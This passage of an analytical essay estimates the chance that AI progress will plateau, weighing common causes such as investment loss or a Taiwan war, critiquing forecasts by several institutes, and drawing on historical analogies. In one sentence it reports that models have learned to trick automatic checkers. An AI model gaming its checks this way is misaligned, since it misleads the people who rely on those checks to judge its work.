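0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0016 = 0.0415

The total probability that all drivers stall together is about 4.2%, and the common cause accounts for 96% of it. Halving each driver's own chance of stalling would lower the total only to 4.0%, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to about 2.2%.

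A common cause can make the drivers stall together without a single dramatic event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that deep learning is close to an undiscovered limit. If it is, each driver has a 60% chance of stalling, and if it isn't, about 16%. Each driver's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four stall is 1.3%, eight times the figure for independent drivers.

A stall can also spread from one driver to the next. Suppose model training still has a 20% chance of stalling, and agents stall 60% of the time when training does. If both stall, automated research follows 80% of the time, and robotics then follows 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 3.8% chance that all four stall, or 9.6% if robotics is left out.

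A plateau would therefore almost certainly come from a cause common to all the drivers or from a stall that spreads from one driver to the others. Good news about individual drivers, such as a better robot or a higher coding score, barely changes the probability of a plateau.

### Which common causes matter most

A cause adds much to the probability of a plateau only if it is reasonably likely, affects most of the drivers and lasts for years. None of the causes examined so far clearly meets all three conditions. The ranking below is a judgement, and the first two causes could easily swap places.

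1. Disappointing results from training, combined with a loss of investment. Weak models would discourage investors, and less money would mean fewer experiments that might fix the models. Either problem alone would probably cause only a slowdown.
2. A blockade or war over Taiwan. This would affect all four drivers for years, but it would probably cause a plateau only if a deep recession also cut research.
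3. An international halt. This could cause a plateau without help from any other cause, but it looks unlikely without a severe accident.
4. Shortages of electricity, memory or chipmaking machines. These are likely to some degree, but they would slow growth rather than end it.
5. Pauses by individual companies and local opposition to data centres. These have already happened, but competitors or other locations can usually take over the work.

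These causes can also trigger one another. For example, a war over Taiwan would frighten investors, and a severe accident could lead to new laws and less funding. A plateau is more likely to come from such a combination than from a single cause.

### How the appliedAI Institute arrived at 5%

The appliedAI Institute estimates a 5% probability of a plateau over 36 months, a 50% probability of progress at the recent pace, and a 45% probability of acceleration. It calls its method "structured judgment", uses no formula, and gives no ranges for its estimates. It weights the four drivers roughly equally and treats automated research as the factor most likely to decide whether progress continues at the recent pace or accelerates.

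The appliedAI Institute justifies the 5% by pointing to strong progress in every driver. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 12% to 73%. AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, and some factory robots succeed 99% of the time. In the web edition, the institute adds that investment of more than $600 billion in 2026 ensures further progress, and that efficiency gains alone would bring meaningful improvements.

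All this is good evidence that progress hadn't stalled when the institute wrote. It is much weaker evidence about the next three years, because the institute considers an outside shock the only plausible route to a plateau, and a war could stop drivers that are advancing well as easily as ones that are already faltering. The 5% must therefore be mostly the chance of a severe enough shock, yet the institute doesn't estimate the likelihood of a war, a major accident or a shortage of resources. It also excludes computing power and regulation from its drivers, although a shock would probably act through one or the other.

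The institute says that a serious accident, a regulatory halt or faults that developers can't fix would raise its probability of a plateau. A conflict over chips would also make it reconsider, but the effect would depend on the circumstances. It promises to publish an explanation only when a probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, so the figure for a plateau could double to 10% or fall to zero without requiring one. The figure is best read as "unlikely" rather than as a precise estimate.

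The probability also depends on when the three-year period starts. The ECI record rose by 12 points between December 2025 and September 2026, so a period that began in early 2026 already exceeds the 5-point threshold for a plateau. A shock in 2028 would therefore come too late to make 2026 to 2029 a plateau, though it could start a later one. Hobbs and colleagues likewise note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off.

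The chance that a plateau begins at some point is higher than the chance that it fills one particular period. A 5% chance of a shock over three years is about 1.7% a year. If that rate stayed the same for a decade, the chance of at least one shock would be about 16%.

### Why the OECD gave no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they considered the uncertainties too great. They interviewed nine experts, eight from universities and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The interviewers asked what AI would be able to do in 2030, what it would still fail at and what evidence supported these views, but they did not ask how likely a plateau was.

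The performance these experts expected in 2030 matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. But all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought progress could halt, while others thought AI could far exceed human abilities by 2030. The experts had little confidence in their predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues concluded that none of the scenarios could be ruled out.

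Someone can consider a plateau plausible without predicting one, so this view is compatible with the appliedAI Institute's statement that "no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation". A probability of 5% or 15% would fit both.

The two organisations also relied on different people. To support its 45% estimate for acceleration, the institute cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who know about unreleased models but also have a commercial interest in high expectations. The academics the OECD interviewed have less commercial interest, but most of them probably know less about the companies' upcoming releases.

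Leaving out a probability avoids false precision, but readers may substitute a worse guess of their own. Someone who assumes the OECD's four scenarios are equally likely would give a halt a 25% chance, which nothing in the paper supports. The interviews suggest that a halt is less likely than the two middle scenarios, but not how much less likely.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Bengio, provides little independent confirmation of the scenario paper. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the scenario paper contributed to the Safety Report. Members of the Safety Report's writing team also gave Hobbs and colleagues input on the scenario paper, and Bengio was one of the nine people interviewed for it. Agreement between the two documents should therefore count as roughly one opinion.

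The UK's Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but one of its key findings is a forecast, with no probability attached, that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". None of its five scenarios describes a plateau, but this is weaker evidence against one than it appears, because experts chose the original 2023 set from a shortlist of 13 for being the most diverse and informative, not the most likely.

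### Surveys without a plateau option

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). In 2025 the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate.

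The 28% is for the slow scenario, not specifically for a plateau. In that scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objects that this is far too much progress for the lowest option, and suggests one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031. Connacher Murphy, an author of the survey, replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so the slow option also covers anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario.

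The result is less useful here because panellists who expected a plateau had to give the same answer as those who expected a substantial slowdown. And if panellists disagreed about what AI could already do, the same answer could mean no progress to one and several years of progress to another.

Bouchard also found that the survey asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. An expert who was 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who was only 51% sure. The institute later corrected its report, which now describes the figures as expected shares of the panel.

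How a survey asks about unlikely events can also change the answers enormously. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. Murphy regards this as a problem specific to very low probabilities. A plateau is probably not that unlikely, but the result still suggests that the difference between 3% and 8% means little.

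Forecasting websites such as Metaculus collect predictions of when particular things will happen, including the arrival of general AI. These predictions set a loose upper limit on the probability of a plateau. A forecaster who gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2029 can't consistently give more than 70% to a plateau that lasts until then. Beyond that, the date a forecaster expects is little guide to how likely they think a plateau is, because someone who expects general AI in 2050 may foresee steady progress until then, and someone who expects it in 2032 may still think a plateau quite possible.

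| Forecast | What it asks | What it says about a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| appliedAI Institute | Chance of only marginal improvement over 36 months | Direct estimate, mostly of an outside shock |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Expected AI performance in 2030 | Direct evidence, but no probabilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute, scenarios | Share of the panel choosing each scenario | Little, because the lowest option includes real progress |
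| Forecasting Research Institute, benchmarks | Future scores on particular tests | Useful for one skill at a time |
| Metaculus, household robots | When robots will do various chores | Useful for robotics only |
| Metaculus, general AI | When general AI will arrive | Only a loose upper limit |

Bouchard reports a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for household robots, later than the slow scenario assumes. This supports the criticism that the scenario requires too much progress, at least in robotics.

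### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to check. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
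| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 at about the time of the survey, so some respondents may have seen the older scores. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast that scores would plateau in 2025 would have missed by an average of 30 points, even starting from o3's scores.

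The respondents also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. This matters for the first common cause in the ranking because revenue makes developers less dependent on investor confidence.

The survey covers only one year, and its respondents tended to expect fast progress. The organisers recruited most of them through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and people with such views will tend to forecast well in any year of rapid progress. Yet respondents who expected this to happen after 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. Someone who forecasts next year's scores well may therefore still be wrong about the next decade.

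Other panels have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Experts were clearly too pessimistic about the programming test as well, since GPT-5.2 quickly reached their forecast for 2030. But their error was smaller than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that reaching the forecast meant solving five of 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

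In CFG's plateau scenario from April 2025, money for large data centres becomes harder to find by the end of that year, and general progress has flattened by late 2026. Instead, the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, and the ECI record rose by 17 points between August 2025 and September 2026. The scenario also has talk of an AI arms race largely fading by early 2027, but in November 2026 the United States was still tightening its limits on chip exports to China.

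Other parts of the scenario have held up better. Coding agents have become routine in software teams, and models learn to trick automatic checkers. CFG's expectation of slow adoption also looks reasonable, at least in Europe, where the appliedAI Institute puts the share of businesses using AI at about 13%. But these parts mainly limit how useful AI is. The assumptions that were meant to stop frontier progress, a data wall and a lack of money, have failed so far. CFG presented the plateau as one of five scenarios, so this isn't a failed prediction, and both problems could still appear later.

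### Plateaus in other technologies

Other technologies advanced quickly for decades and then levelled off. Hobbs and colleagues use airliners as an example. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, flew about as fast as a modern Boeing 787. Engineers could build faster airliners, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it used a great deal of fuel and was too loud to fly supersonically over most land. Speeds levelled off because few customers would pay for faster flights. AI could plateau for a similar reason if a much larger training run were possible but nobody expected to earn back its cost.

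Antibiotics are a closer match to the first common cause in the ranking. Researchers discovered most of the classes in use today between the 1940s and the 1960s, largely by screening soil microbes. After that, they kept finding the same substances. New antibiotics also earned little, because patients take them only briefly and doctors hold the best ones in reserve. Many large drug companies left the field, so there was less money to look for a new method. AI developers are in a much better commercial position than antibiotic developers were.

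AI has had its own setbacks, known as AI winters. Funding fell in the mid-1970s, after critics pointed out how little the research had delivered, and again in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs that followed hand-written rules. Two winters in the 70 years since the field began imply a chance of about 8% that another starts in any three-year period. However, a winter isn't necessarily a plateau. In 1997, when neural networks were still out of fashion, researchers published the LSTM, a type of neural network that later became widely used in translation and speech recognition.

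These examples are a biased sample, because people who look for plateaus pick technologies that had one. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing for more than half a century, despite repeated predictions that it would stop. Processor clock speeds leveled off in the mid-2000s, when faster chips began to overheat, but manufacturers put several processors on each chip and computers continued to improve. AI developers made a similar change when they shifted effort from larger pretraining runs to reasoning.

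The historical record doesn't give a reliable probability that AI progress will stall, but it does show the limits of extrapolation. Airliners flew at roughly 100 knots in 1930 and 500 in 1960. A forecaster who extended that trend would have been right for 30 years, then wrongly predicted 2,500 knots for 1990. Nothing in the speed record up to 1960 showed that the trend was about to end. Forecasters who knew about drag and fuel costs could have done better. Similarly, AI forecasters could study chips, money and training methods as well as the trend.

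A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that a trend will continue. If we know only that a trend has lasted n years, the chance that it lasts another three is (n + 1)/(n + 4). Deep learning has advanced quickly for about 14 years, since a neural network won a major image recognition contest in 2012, so the formula gives an 83% chance of three more years and a 17% chance of a break. The chance of a plateau is probably lower than 17%, because a break could also be a slowdown and we know more about AI than how long it has been advancing.
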